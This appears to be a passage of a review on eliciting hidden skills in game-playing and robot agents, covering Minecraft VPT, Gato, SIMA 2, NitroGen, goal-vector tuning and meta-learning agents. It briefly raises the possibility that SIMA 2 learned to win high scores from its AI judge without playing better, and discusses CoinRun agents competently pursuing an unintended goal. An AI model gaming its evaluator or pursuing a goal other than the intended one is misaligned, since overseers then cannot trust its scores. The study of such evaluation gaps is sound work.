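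If this carries over to fine-tuning, greater breadth should raise an agent's zero-shot score and leave a smaller elicitation gap. Breadth would then poorly explain the large gains on Hopper and Walker, which the agent could not solve zero-shot. But the result may not carry over. In the ten-collection experiment, Seth and colleagues made the later collections more varied along with the earlier ones, so the agent with the broadest experience also had the most to learn each time. Fine-tuning in XLand and Kinetix concentrated on a single task, and a broadly trained agent might adapt to one level quickly even if it makes slow progress on 65,536 combinations at once.

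## Do agents trained on recorded behaviour have skills they do not show?

The agents described so far learned mainly from reward, but many game-playing agents and robot policies begin by imitating recordings of people. An agent that copies everybody will usually do what most people do, even if it also learned something better from the recordings. This is a particular reason to expect such agents to have hidden skills.

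OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agent provides the fullest evidence. Its first scores understated what it had learned from videos, but its most impressive results came only after a huge amount of further practice. The evidence on newer agents in unseen games is less complete, because one major study reports a zero-shot score but no from-scratch baseline, and another reports a from-scratch baseline but no zero-shot score.

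### Why a good imitator can look unskilled

The usual way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to predict the next action in a recording. Training minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

a sum that grows whenever the policy gave a low probability to the action aₜ that the person took after seeing o₁ to oₜ. The policy that does best gives each action the frequency it has among the recorded people in that situation. Suppose that 98 players out of 100 keep chopping wood at some point and two build a furnace. A perfect imitator will build a furnace 2% of the time, even if it can carry out every step.

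Reinforcement learning can change those proportions. This imitator builds about 20 furnaces in 1,000 episodes, and rewarding them makes the actions that led to them more probable. But if a task needs three independent choices that are each this rare, the imitator completes it about once in 125,000 episodes, and training may never produce a success to reward.

Many behaviour-cloned agents also take no goal as input, so they cannot be told to build a furnace. Their zero-shot score measures how often they build one without being told to. This is a milder form of Harding and Sharadin's problem of models that never attempt a task.

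Cloning can exaggerate the most common behaviour in the recordings. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found that people playing Minecraft press nothing 35% of the time, while early versions of their cloned agent often pressed nothing more than 95% of the time. To fix this, the researchers had to delete idle moments from the recordings.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

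Minecraft players gather materials from a world made of blocks and make tools that let them mine the next material. They turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, which they need to make a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. The agent sees the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard 20 times a second.

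Online videos of the game do not record which keys the player pressed. Baker and his colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software logged their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a labelling network, which infers each action from the frames before and after it and predicts 90.6% of keypresses correctly. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained the agent, a network with half a billion weights, to imitate the labelled play.

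Zero-shot, the agent chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and occasionally made a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour-long game, against 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further in the sequence of tools. Its training videos show people doing all of this and more, so these were not strictly held-out tasks. A hidden skill is more plausible here than in XLand because the videos at least included the behaviour that the agent failed to produce.

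### What more imitation added

Baker and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on videos about the early part of the game. It then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behaviour. These videos were a subset of the 70,000 hours it had already trained on, so the fine-tuning supplied no new demonstrations. The gain is therefore about as close to pure elicitation as changing the weights can get.

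The researchers collected the second set of recordings by giving contractors ten minutes to build a simple house. They then fine-tuned the agent on this new play for about six hours on 16 processors. The agent made 59 times as many planks and 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time. If the 213-fold increase applies to the average of 0.19 tables an hour, the agent was making about 40 an hour, more than any player needs. The contractors' play included the steps for making tools, so the agent may have learned them from those recordings.

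A further comparison suggests that the agent did not learn everything during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent saved at different points in its original training. Zero-shot performance stopped improving about a third of the way through, but performance after fine-tuning kept improving in copies saved later. So for most of its training, the agent was learning something from the videos that the zero-shot test did not detect. A network trained on the house recordings alone did far worse.

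The zero-shot test also did not predict which size of network would do best after fine-tuning. The smallest of three, with 71 million weights, did best zero-shot, but the largest did best after fine-tuning on the house recordings. Baker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the larger networks had fitted too closely to the look of online videos, which differs slightly from the game used in testing, and needed only a few training steps to adjust.

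### Reinforcement learning and the diamond pickaxe

The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Skilled people usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, with larger rewards for later items. To save computing power, the researchers used a version with 248 million weights.

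| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | Final reward | What it learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Almost none | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Agent cloned from all the videos | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| The same agent after early-game fine-tuning | 25 | The whole sequence, including a diamond pickaxe |

The last agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

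The untrained network's failure is weak evidence about how much of this sequence the cloned agent had already learned. Breaking a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a policy with a one-half chance of attacking at each step would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts. As in XLand, the baseline never got far enough to be a useful comparison for the later steps.

A different comparison tells us more. Baker and colleagues worried that the agent would lose skills it had not yet had a chance to use. It had trained on videos of people smelting iron, for instance, and "may have some latent ability" to do so, but it would get no reward for this until it had mastered many earlier steps. They therefore added a penalty,

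ρ · KL(π_pre, π),

where the KL divergence measures how far the current policy π has moved from a frozen copy of the policy before reinforcement learning, π_pre. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each round of training, so the agent was gradually freed to pursue reward.

The agent reached diamonds when trained with the penalty, but without it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already make at the start. The penalty carries no information about rewards or recipes and only keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour, so the earlier policy probably contained something useful for the later steps that its zero-shot score did not reflect. Part of the difference may come from steadier training, since without the penalty the researchers had to cut the learning rate to about a seventh of its usual value to get even the four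 basic items. Each result comes from a single training run.

Making the diamond pickaxe does not qualify as a latent skill, because the agent needed a lot of further training to learn it. It played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 233,000 hours, more than three times the length of all the videos it had learned from. It also received a reward for each intermediate item, so it learned the route in stages. The videos gave it habits that made this learning possible, but that does not show it could already make the pickaxe.

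### Gato and the four held-out tasks

DeepMind's Gato is a single network trained on recordings of hundreds of tasks, including video games and robot control, and on text and captioned images. Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022, *A Generalist Agent*) kept four tasks out of its training, then fine-tuned a version with 364 million weights on a limited number of demonstrations of each.

"A Generalist Agent" compares Gato with an untrained network and with two versions pre-trained on narrower data. One was pre-trained only on tasks from the same family as the held-out task, and the other only on images and text. Comparing Gato with these two versions helps show which part of the pre-training mattered.

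| Held-out task | Pre-training on everything | Pre-training on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole attached to a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Worse than no pre-training |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | No better than pre-training on the same family | Some benefit |
| Boxing on the Atari games console | Apparently worse than no pre-training | Apparently worse than no pre-training |

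On the apple task, pre-training on related tasks was enough to bring the agent near the maximum reward. On boxing, however, a network fine-tuned without any pre-training seemed to do better than every pre-trained version, including the one that had learned from other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that boxing looks too different from the rest of the training data for pre-training to help. An assessor who fine-tuned only the pre-trained agent on boxing could have mistaken ordinary learning for a hidden skill.

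The researchers report these results as learning curves and give no zero-shot scores in the text. The comparison therefore shows where pre-training made learning easier, but it does not measure an elicitation gap.

The robot experiments with Gato come closer to isolating a skill. Gato had learned to stack a red object on a blue one with a robot arm. Its zero-shot success rate with new shapes was, for example, 24.5% on one set and 66.5% on another. After fine-tuning on ten recorded episodes with the new shapes, it matched the expert policy that had made the recordings.

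Reed and colleagues then changed the goal to stacking blue on green. They recorded 500 demonstrations, totalling two hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It consistently moved towards the blue object and sometimes placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up.

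The from-scratch network had thus learned from the demonstrations which object to move, but not how to stack it securely. Gato very likely learned much of that skill in its earlier training. But before fine-tuning, Gato's success rate on red-on-blue with the same set of shapes was only 24.5%, so the demonstrations probably improved its handling as well. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because changing the colours also changes which shape goes on top. *RoboCat* (2023), a later work on robot arms that largely follows Gato's training procedure, fine-tunes on a similar number of demonstrations, 100 to 1,000 per task.

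### SIMA 2 and practice without demonstrations

SIMA 2 is a newer agent that follows plain-language instructions such as "gather the berries", so a tester can at least ask it for the behaviour being tested. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it by training Gemini Flash-Lite, a model that handles language and images, on recordings of people playing 3D games, and then using reinforcement learning in those games.

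The team tested it zero-shot in two games left out of this training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, it beat its predecessor by over ten points. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks, so a low score in either game is weak evidence that an agent lacks general skill.

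SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA without any new human demonstrations. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. It succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first, but eventually succeeded on all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players.

The SIMA Team describes some of this as acquiring new skills, such as putting out a campfire. The results do not show whether the agent learned these skills during practice or only learned to use them in an unfamiliar game. The team does not report how much practice the agent needed, or how another starting policy would do with the same practice. An untrained network would almost certainly fail, so a better baseline would be Gemini Flash-Lite before it learned from gameplay. That model succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training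 games, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. If Flash-Lite improved as quickly in ASKA as SIMA 2 did, the training on other games would have contributed little.

The agent may also have learned to get high scores without playing better, because the same Gemini-based system judged both the practice and the final results. But after a broader round of practice, the agent got much further than before in an ordinary game where people gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. The scoring therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

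In one test of a kind that the XLand study lacked, the team let SIMA 2 practise in computer-generated city scenes and then tested it on different tasks in natural landscapes. It improved on most of those too. It can't have improved by memorising routes, so the practice must have changed something more general, such as how it searches for an object. Practice could have strengthened an old search habit or taught a better one, so both explanations remain open.

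### NitroGen has the baseline but lacks the first score

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to imitate the players in 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show a picture of the player's controller on screen, so that software could read which buttons the player pressed. The agent sees one frame at a time and takes no instructions.

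To test transfer to each of two games, the researchers left that game out of pre-training and then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of it. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch with the same data and computing power. The pre-trained agent's success rate was on average 10% higher than that network's on a game with randomly generated levels, viewed from above at an angle, and 25% higher on a 3D action game.

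With 30 hours of recordings from the action game, the pre-trained agent's advantage over the network trained from scratch was 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% on tasks involving mechanics specific to that game. These gains are relative, so 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 50% to 76%. The network trained from scratch therefore reached about two-thirds of the pre-trained agent's success rate in combat, and 95% of that rate on the game-specific tasks. Most of what the fine-tuned agent could do in this game could evidently be learned from the 30 hours alone.

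Magne and colleagues report zero-shot results for games in general but none for the withheld games, so the reader cannot tell what fine-tuning added to the agent's starting ability. They state more plainly in the abstract of the later conference version of *NitroGen* that transfer to unseen games happens "when fine-tuned".

In *nitrogen sonic3 ft*, a hobbyist experiment that has had no formal review, BotGoesBrrr measured how far NitroGen got through a level of Sonic the Hedgehog 3. NitroGen reached an average position of 7,788 zero-shot, little better than the 6,693 for random play, and 11,369 after fine-tuning on 27 minutes of demonstration. A separate policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning averaged 11,513 after five million steps, but it got stuck at a loop that the fine-tuned agent passed at least once.

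The 27 minutes of demonstration made a large difference. But the from-scratch policy learned from reward, not from the demonstration, so it can't show how much an untrained copy of NitroGen would have learned from the same demonstration. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether NitroGen had a hidden ability to play Sonic.

### Robots that learn from one demonstration

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train them to imitate a large collection of demonstrations, and then about 50 more for each target task. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage of reinforcement learning, called RIPT-VLA, in which the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

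The policy makes K attempts from the same starting position. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

A_k = R_k − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠k} R_j.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/7. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the method discards the group. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally. At a success rate of 4%, about 28% of groups of eight would contain a success, compared with about one group in 1,250 at a success rate of one in 10,000.

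After cloning a single demonstration, a model succeeded in about 4% of attempts, and fifteen rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to 97%. Tan and colleagues say the method "unlocks" latent skills from pre-training, and the speed of the improvement is some evidence for this.

However, the model had already learned from the demonstration when it scored 4%, so this is not a zero-shot score. Fifteen rounds could also include a large number of attempts, because the method keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results. The rise from 4% to 97% does not show how well an untrained network would do with the same demonstration and number of attempts, and the claim about pre-training depends on that comparison.

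How the policy represents its options also matters. Some of these models predict one precise movement and assign no probabilities to alternatives. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) explains that RIPT-VLA makes reinforcement learning possible on such a model by adding a component that predicts how widely to vary each movement. The robot then tries small variations on its usual action. Reinforcement learning can use these to find a more accurate grip, but if the original recordings contained a rare and quite different strategy, the model may not have kept it as a separate option that reward could strengthen.

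Reinforcement learning added much less when there were more demonstrations. It raised OpenVLA-OFT, which had already learned its target tasks well by imitation, from 96.7% to 97.5%. With enough recorded examples, ordinary imitation can largely supply what reinforcement learning brought out in the one-demonstration case.

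## What can a new goal bring out while the weights stay frozen?

Fine-tuning changes an agent's weights, so a better score afterwards doesn't show whether the agent already had the skill or learned it during fine-tuning. An assessor can avoid much of that doubt by freezing the weights and changing only the agent's goal, because the existing weights were already able to produce whatever the agent then does.

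Researchers raised a Minecraft agent's success rate at building a tower from near zero to 50% by giving it two goals in turn instead of one. Searches for better goal vectors have improved average scores by roughly 10% to 80% on tasks that agents could already partly do. But a carefully chosen input can supply part of the solution. Some failing agents are competently pursuing a goal that the tester did not intend, which a score on the intended goal does not reveal.

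### Capturing a cube in XLand

The XLand agent's goals are logical formulas, so a tester can ask for a new game by writing one. Suppose two players compete to keep a black cube on their own floor. The first player's goal is

on(black cube, blue floor) ∧ not(on(black cube, red floor)),

where ∧ means "and". The second player's goal is the same with the two floors swapped. If the cube lies across the edge between the floors, it is on both of them and neither player earns a reward.

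The agent never trained on capture the flag, but Stooke and colleagues report that it usually carries the opponent's cube home in a harder version, where each player needs both cubes on its own floor. It had trained on many other goals built from the same kinds of statement, so it could reuse what it had learned about finding a named object, carrying it and putting it down on a named floor. The goal language has about 200 simple statements, which testers can combine into more than 10^18 goals with three alternatives of three statements each.

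The network's design helps the agent read an unfamiliar goal formula. One part keeps a memory of what the agent has seen, without reference to the goal. Another predicts whether each statement in the goal is currently true. A third uses the goal to select relevant information from the memory. If the goal offers alternatives joined by "or", the network estimates the future reward from each and can switch between them. In one test, the goal allowed the agent to take a black pyramid to an orange floor or a yellow sphere. The agent was about to take it to the floor when the sphere came into view, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

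The formula states only what the agent should achieve, so the skill to achieve it has to come from the agent's weights. The best agent from the fourth generation of training, given the same goal in capture the flag, could reach the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way back.

### Switching goals midway

Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal during an episode, which never happened in training. They used 500 test tasks whose goals each consisted of a single statement, and the other players stood still. They lengthened the episode by half, to 1,350 timesteps. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, when its reward did not count, and then received a different goal for the remaining 900, the length of an ordinary episode.

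For comparison, the researchers wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, so that it approached the second goal as if the episode had just begun. It scored almost exactly the same as the agent that kept its memory.

This shows that the agent is robust to a changed goal. The researchers compared two ways of starting on the same goal. An agent that kept pursuing its first goal would have done worse than the one with the wiped memory, so the goal input still controls the agent's behaviour. But the experiment does not show that a new goal can recover a failed skill, because the agent had not failed at these tasks before. The researchers drew them from the general test set, where it nearly always earned some reward.

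The agent with its memory intact had spent a minute in the world before it received the second goal, much as Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats had wandered the maze. That minute gave it no visible advantage, perhaps because goals with one statement are too easy for knowledge of the layout to matter.

### One network, many behaviours

Many goal-conditioned agents take their goal as a vector of numbers, z. Each value of z makes the same frozen network behave differently, so the weights contain a whole family of policies. A zero-shot test tries only one of them, the policy for the vector z₀ that the tester happened to supply. If J(z) is the agent's average reward with vector z, then

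max J(z) ≥ J(z₀),

where the maximum is over all possible vectors. The difference between the two sides is the most that an assessor could gain by changing the vector alone.

How good z₀ is depends on how the tester turns a task into a vector. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, study agents that have a fixed rule for this. One kind uses the forward-backward method, which trains a family of policies without any reward. It learns two functions:

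- B(s) turns a state of the world into a vector.
- F(s, a, z) is a vector that summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z.

Training adjusts F and B until the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) matches how often the agent will visit each state s′, relative to how common that state is in the training data. Later visits count for less.

Now suppose a tester supplies a reward r(s) for each state. The agent's expected future reward is the sum, over all states, of how much it will visit each one times the reward there. In terms of the two functions, that is

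F(s, a, z)ᵀ E[r(s′)B(s′)],

where E is the average over states in the training data. The policy for z always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. The tester can therefore make it pick the action with the highest expected reward by setting

z = E[r(s)B(s)].

If the reward is 1 in some states and 0 elsewhere, z points in the same direction as the average of B over the rewarded states. The tester computes z from old data, so the agent needs no practice on the task.

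The rule gives the best policy only if the learned functions are accurate, and in practice they are approximations. The vectors have a few hundred components, so B may leave out a detail the reward depends on. The old data may also contain few of the rewarded states. And the network has to learn very many policies at once, so the policy for a given z may not be the best even for the reward z represents.

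### Searching for a better vector

Sikchi and colleagues looked for better values of z while keeping the policy's weights frozen. Their method, LoLA, starts from the vector the rule gives and samples several others nearby. It runs the policy with each of these for 100 or 250 steps from the same state, then moves towards the vectors that led to more reward than the average of the others. In their robot training, Tan and colleagues compared attempts in the same way but used the result to change the weights.

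The researchers tested four kinds of agent on 64 simulated tasks, 45 of which involved controlling a humanoid body. After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved on the zero-shot score by about 40% on the humanoid tasks and about 10% on the others. Over the full 300 episodes, searching for z improved on the zero-shot score by 40–50% on the humanoid tasks and 10–30% on the others. The frozen networks therefore contained better policies than the ones the rule had selected.

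The agents could already partly do the tasks on which they improved, so these gains show that a zero-shot score can understate an agent's ability. No agent went from failing a task to mastering it, as happened in XLand's Make Follow Easy. The researchers report results for the search settings that worked best across the tasks, which may slightly overstate how well the method works.

LoLA can restart the world from any state it has visited, which few assessors could do outside a simulator. A second method, ReLA, doesn't need such restarts. It trains a small extra network to predict reward and uses that network only to guide the search. On the simpler bodies, ReLA did about as well as LoLA by the end of 300 episodes, but its score sometimes fell at first.

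When Sikchi and colleagues changed all the policy's weights instead, performance fell much more sharply at the start. On the humanoid tasks, the agent lost its skills within a few training steps and did not quickly recover them. An assessor with a small training budget could therefore get a lower score from the fine-tuned agent than from the original.

### Giving the Minecraft agent a goal

OpenAI's Minecraft agent took no goal as input. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it once to follow goals, then studied how its behaviour depended on the goal it received.

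The researchers used MineCLIP, an existing network that converts both text and 16-frame video clips of Minecraft into vectors. To make training examples, they picked a moment in a recording of play and labelled the steps leading up to it with that moment's vector, as if the player had been aiming for it. A second network translates text into the vector of a matching clip. It trained on 2,000 instructions that people had paired with short clips, plus 8,000 that a language model wrote and MineCLIP matched to clips. The whole process cost about $60 in computing and used roughly 1% as much compute as training the original agent.

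When asked for dirt or wood, the resulting agent, STEVE-1, collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as the version without goals did by default. Part of this gain came from the fine-tuning, which used about a month of recorded play. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave an untrained network the same kind of training, it learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. Chopping wood therefore depended on what the original agent had learned from videos, but digging dirt may not have.

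With its weights frozen, STEVE-1 collected much more when the goal was reworded. The prompt "get dirt" produced an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 12.7), while the longer prompt "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" produced 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Similar rewording gave 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds.

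STEVE-1 also tended to ignore its goal and play as it would have without one. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The network computes a score f for each possible action twice, once with the goal g and once without it. The agent then acts on the combined score

(1 + λ) f(o, g) − λ f(o),

which exaggerates whatever difference the goal makes. Suppose the agent is choosing between digging and walking on, and the goal raises its probability of digging from 1% to 5%. With λ = 5, the combined score raises that probability to over 99%. STEVE-1 collected up to 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt with guidance as without it. A tester who left λ at zero would have badly underestimated how much the agent could collect.

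The largest change came from giving the agent two goals in sequence. When the researchers showed STEVE-1 only a clip of someone building a tower or making wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. When they first showed it a clip of someone gathering the material, then switched to the tower or plank clip after a fixed number of steps, it built a tower in 50% of episodes and made planks in 70%.

This is the closest example in this section to a skill that is absent zero-shot and appears with little effort. The original agent had already made some planks without being asked, so its failure with the single goal was certainly misleading. But the tester supplied the idea of gathering material first. The experiment shows that STEVE-1 could carry out both steps, but not whether it could have worked out their order. Lifshitz and colleagues warn that describing what such an agent can do is an unsolved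 problem, because its abilities depend so strongly on the prompt and the starting conditions.

### Tuning the goal vector

Trying different words explores only the vectors that words happen to produce. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, adjust the vector directly. They start with an ordinary prompt, let the frozen agent make about a hundred attempts, and sort out the best and worst of these by reward or human judgement. They then change the goal vector g to minimise

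−log σ(β[log π(τ⁺ | g) − log π(τ⁺ | g₀) − log π(τ⁻ | g) + log π(τ⁻ | g₀)]).

Here τ⁺ is a good attempt, τ⁻ is a bad one, and log π(τ | g) is the sum of the log probabilities of the actions in an attempt. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, g₀ is the starting vector, and β sets how strongly each comparison counts. The loss falls as the new vector makes the good attempt more likely, and the bad one less likely, than the starting vector did. The researchers repeated the whole process for up to three rounds.

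Zhao and colleagues tuned goal vectors for the Minecraft agents STEVE-1 and GROOT on 17 tasks. Average scores rose by 81.6% for STEVE-1 and 72.0% for GROOT. They then tested the tuned vectors in worlds with different layouts and starting conditions. GROOT's gain held up at 73.8%, but STEVE-1's fell to 36.9%. GROOT's vectors, at least, can't have worked by encoding a route through particular worlds.

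The researchers used four tasks to compare tuning the vector with tuning all the weights, using the same kind of preference training for both. The paper identifies the tasks only by icons, and their scores are on different scales.

| Task | Original agent | Goal vector tuned | All weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.46 |
| B | 42.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| C | 4.91 | 6.58 | 6.00 |
| D | 48.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 |

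Changing the weights worked better than changing the goal vector on two tasks and worse on the other two. An assessor who had only fine-tuned the agent could have taken the rise from 48.3 to 58.4 on the last task for new learning, but the frozen weights reached nearly the same score with a different goal vector. This is some of the best evidence that brief fine-tuning can mostly draw on behaviour an agent already has.

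Zhao and colleagues removed tasks with a zero success rate from the main comparison, so the evidence does not cover tasks that an agent always fails. Their method, like Tan and colleagues' robot training, can learn nothing when every attempt fails in the same way.

### Choosing a robot's noise

Some robot policies have another input that a tester can control. A diffusion policy starts with a set of numbers called noise, normally chosen at random, and refines them in several steps into a movement. Different noise can lead to a different movement.

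Wagenmaker and colleagues, in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leave the diffusion policy unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a second policy that chooses its noise. The second policy's action is the choice of noise, and the diffusion policy is treated as part of the environment, which turns that noise into the robot's movement. One advantage is that the researchers only need to run the diffusion policy forwards. Training it directly would mean working backwards through all its refinement steps, which takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable.

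The frozen policy could have produced each movement by chance, as long as the chosen noise resembles a random draw. But a series of familiar movements can form a new behaviour. A second policy that picks new noise whenever the robot acts can learn when to reach, grip and let go. Success after this kind of training is therefore weaker evidence of what the frozen policy could do than success with one fixed goal vector is.

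### How much could an input teach?

These methods can be compared by how much information the tester supplies. A tester who tries 64 prompts and keeps the best supplies 6 bits, since 2^6 = 64. STEVE-1 acts 20 times a second, so dictating every action in a minute of play would take 1,200 bits even if it had only two possible actions. A choice among 64 prompts can't supply that much information, so nearly all of the behaviour must come from the weights.

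A tuned vector can hold more, up to 4,800 bits if it has 300 numbers stored at 16 bits each. In practice, the amount of feedback limits how much of that space the search can use. A hundred good-or-bad labels give at most 100 bits about what the tester wants, though the recorded attempts also contain information about the game. A longer search could store more, and the limit almost disappears when a second network chooses a new input at every moment.

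A few bits can still contain the hardest part of a solution, however. In Make Follow Easy, for example, the XLand agent never led its follower onto the red floor zero-shot. A tester could replace the agent's goal with

on(me, red floor).

The agent had trained on goals of this kind, so it would probably walk to the red floor and the other player would follow. The frozen agent would then earn a steady reward on a task where it had never scored. But the tester, not the agent, would have worked out that the other player could be led, so the result would show only that the agent can walk to a red floor.

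An assessor can look for this kind of help by asking what someone would need to know to write the new input. Rewording "get dirt" requires no knowledge of how to dig. Telling an agent to gather dirt before it builds requires a little knowledge of building, and writing the substitute goal in Make Follow Easy requires knowing the whole solution. When a computer finds the input, this test doesn't work, so the assessor needs a control, such as running the same search on a frozen network that never had the relevant training. If that network improves as much, the search is supplying the skill.

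### Competent at the wrong thing

Changing the goal input can reveal a skill only if the agent has such an input and follows it. An agent without one can still pursue a goal, but the tester has to infer that goal from the agent's behavior.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or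 dies.

A score that counts only coins is zero in both cases. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether behaviour is directed at a task helps tell them apart. The agent's path hardly changes when the coin moves, so its behaviour is not directed at the coin. But when an obstacle moves, a competent agent jumps in a different place, so its behaviour is directed at something. An assessor who discarded these attempts as irrelevant would miss the agent's skill at getting through the level.

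The agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. "Move right" therefore describes its goal better than "go to the wall".

The agent still responded to the coin to some extent. The researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental collisions. The real agent missed it less often. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

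Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to measure the difference between the two kinds of failure. Their method compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following fixed responses with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that reliably went to the wrong place, and under 7% to one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and the probability of each, which quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

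None of this shows that the original CoinRun agent had a latent skill at fetching coins from anywhere in a level. It could reach the end of levels, so it could probably reach most places along the way, but fetching a coin also requires using the coin's position to decide where to move. The agents that succeeded had been trained differently. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), for example, an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could then find coins placed anywhere.

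*CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to testing whether the original training was enough. Its agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, then kept learning, without any reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that this agent pursued the coin, which reward on the new levels can't have taught it to do. But its weights were no longer frozen, and it used an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new situations, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary agent already knew how to fetch the coin.

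## What can more attempts or a demonstration bring out?

An agent with a memory can improve without changing its weights, because its next action depends on what is in its memory. DeepMind's AdA, which trained in an extended version of XLand, did better on most held-out tasks when it could try them several times. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban solved more levels when researchers made it wait before its first move. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on a set of unfamiliar games when the testing software let it keep more of its own work in memory.

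Only some of this improvement comes from skills the agents already had. Unlike waiting, which only adds time, a second attempt gives an agent new facts about the task.

### Learning in memory

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to improve without any change to its weights. The agent gets several attempts, called trials, at the same task. The world resets to its starting state after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. In π(a | o, g), the observations o now include everything that happened in earlier trials, so the same weights can produce different behaviour on the second trial.

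Training increases the total reward over all k trials,

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k,

averaged over many tasks, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Suppose an agent spends the first trial finding out which of several objects it needs. It may earn nothing in that trial, but it can go straight to the right object in the others. An agent that forgets has to search again every time and earns less. Training therefore favours weights that make the agent explore, remember and reuse what it found.

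In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used this method to train AdA for 100 billion steps. AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can access individual past moments. The team found that a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, could not adapt in this way. Unlike the original XLand agent, AdA also receives its latest reward as an input, which signals when something it tried has worked.

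### The hidden rules of XLand 2.0

XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which turn some objects into others. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The software can hide all of a rule from the agent, or only its condition or one of its objects. The training tasks required a chain of one to four rules. They also contained dead-end rules, which could use up an object the agent needed and make success impossible until the next trial.

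Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials and was tested on up to 13.

In a hand-authored task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA began by trying different combinations, and once it found the right one, it collected those objects more directly. With eight trials, which together take less than six minutes, its reward in the last trial was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the hand-authored tasks.

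### First and last trials

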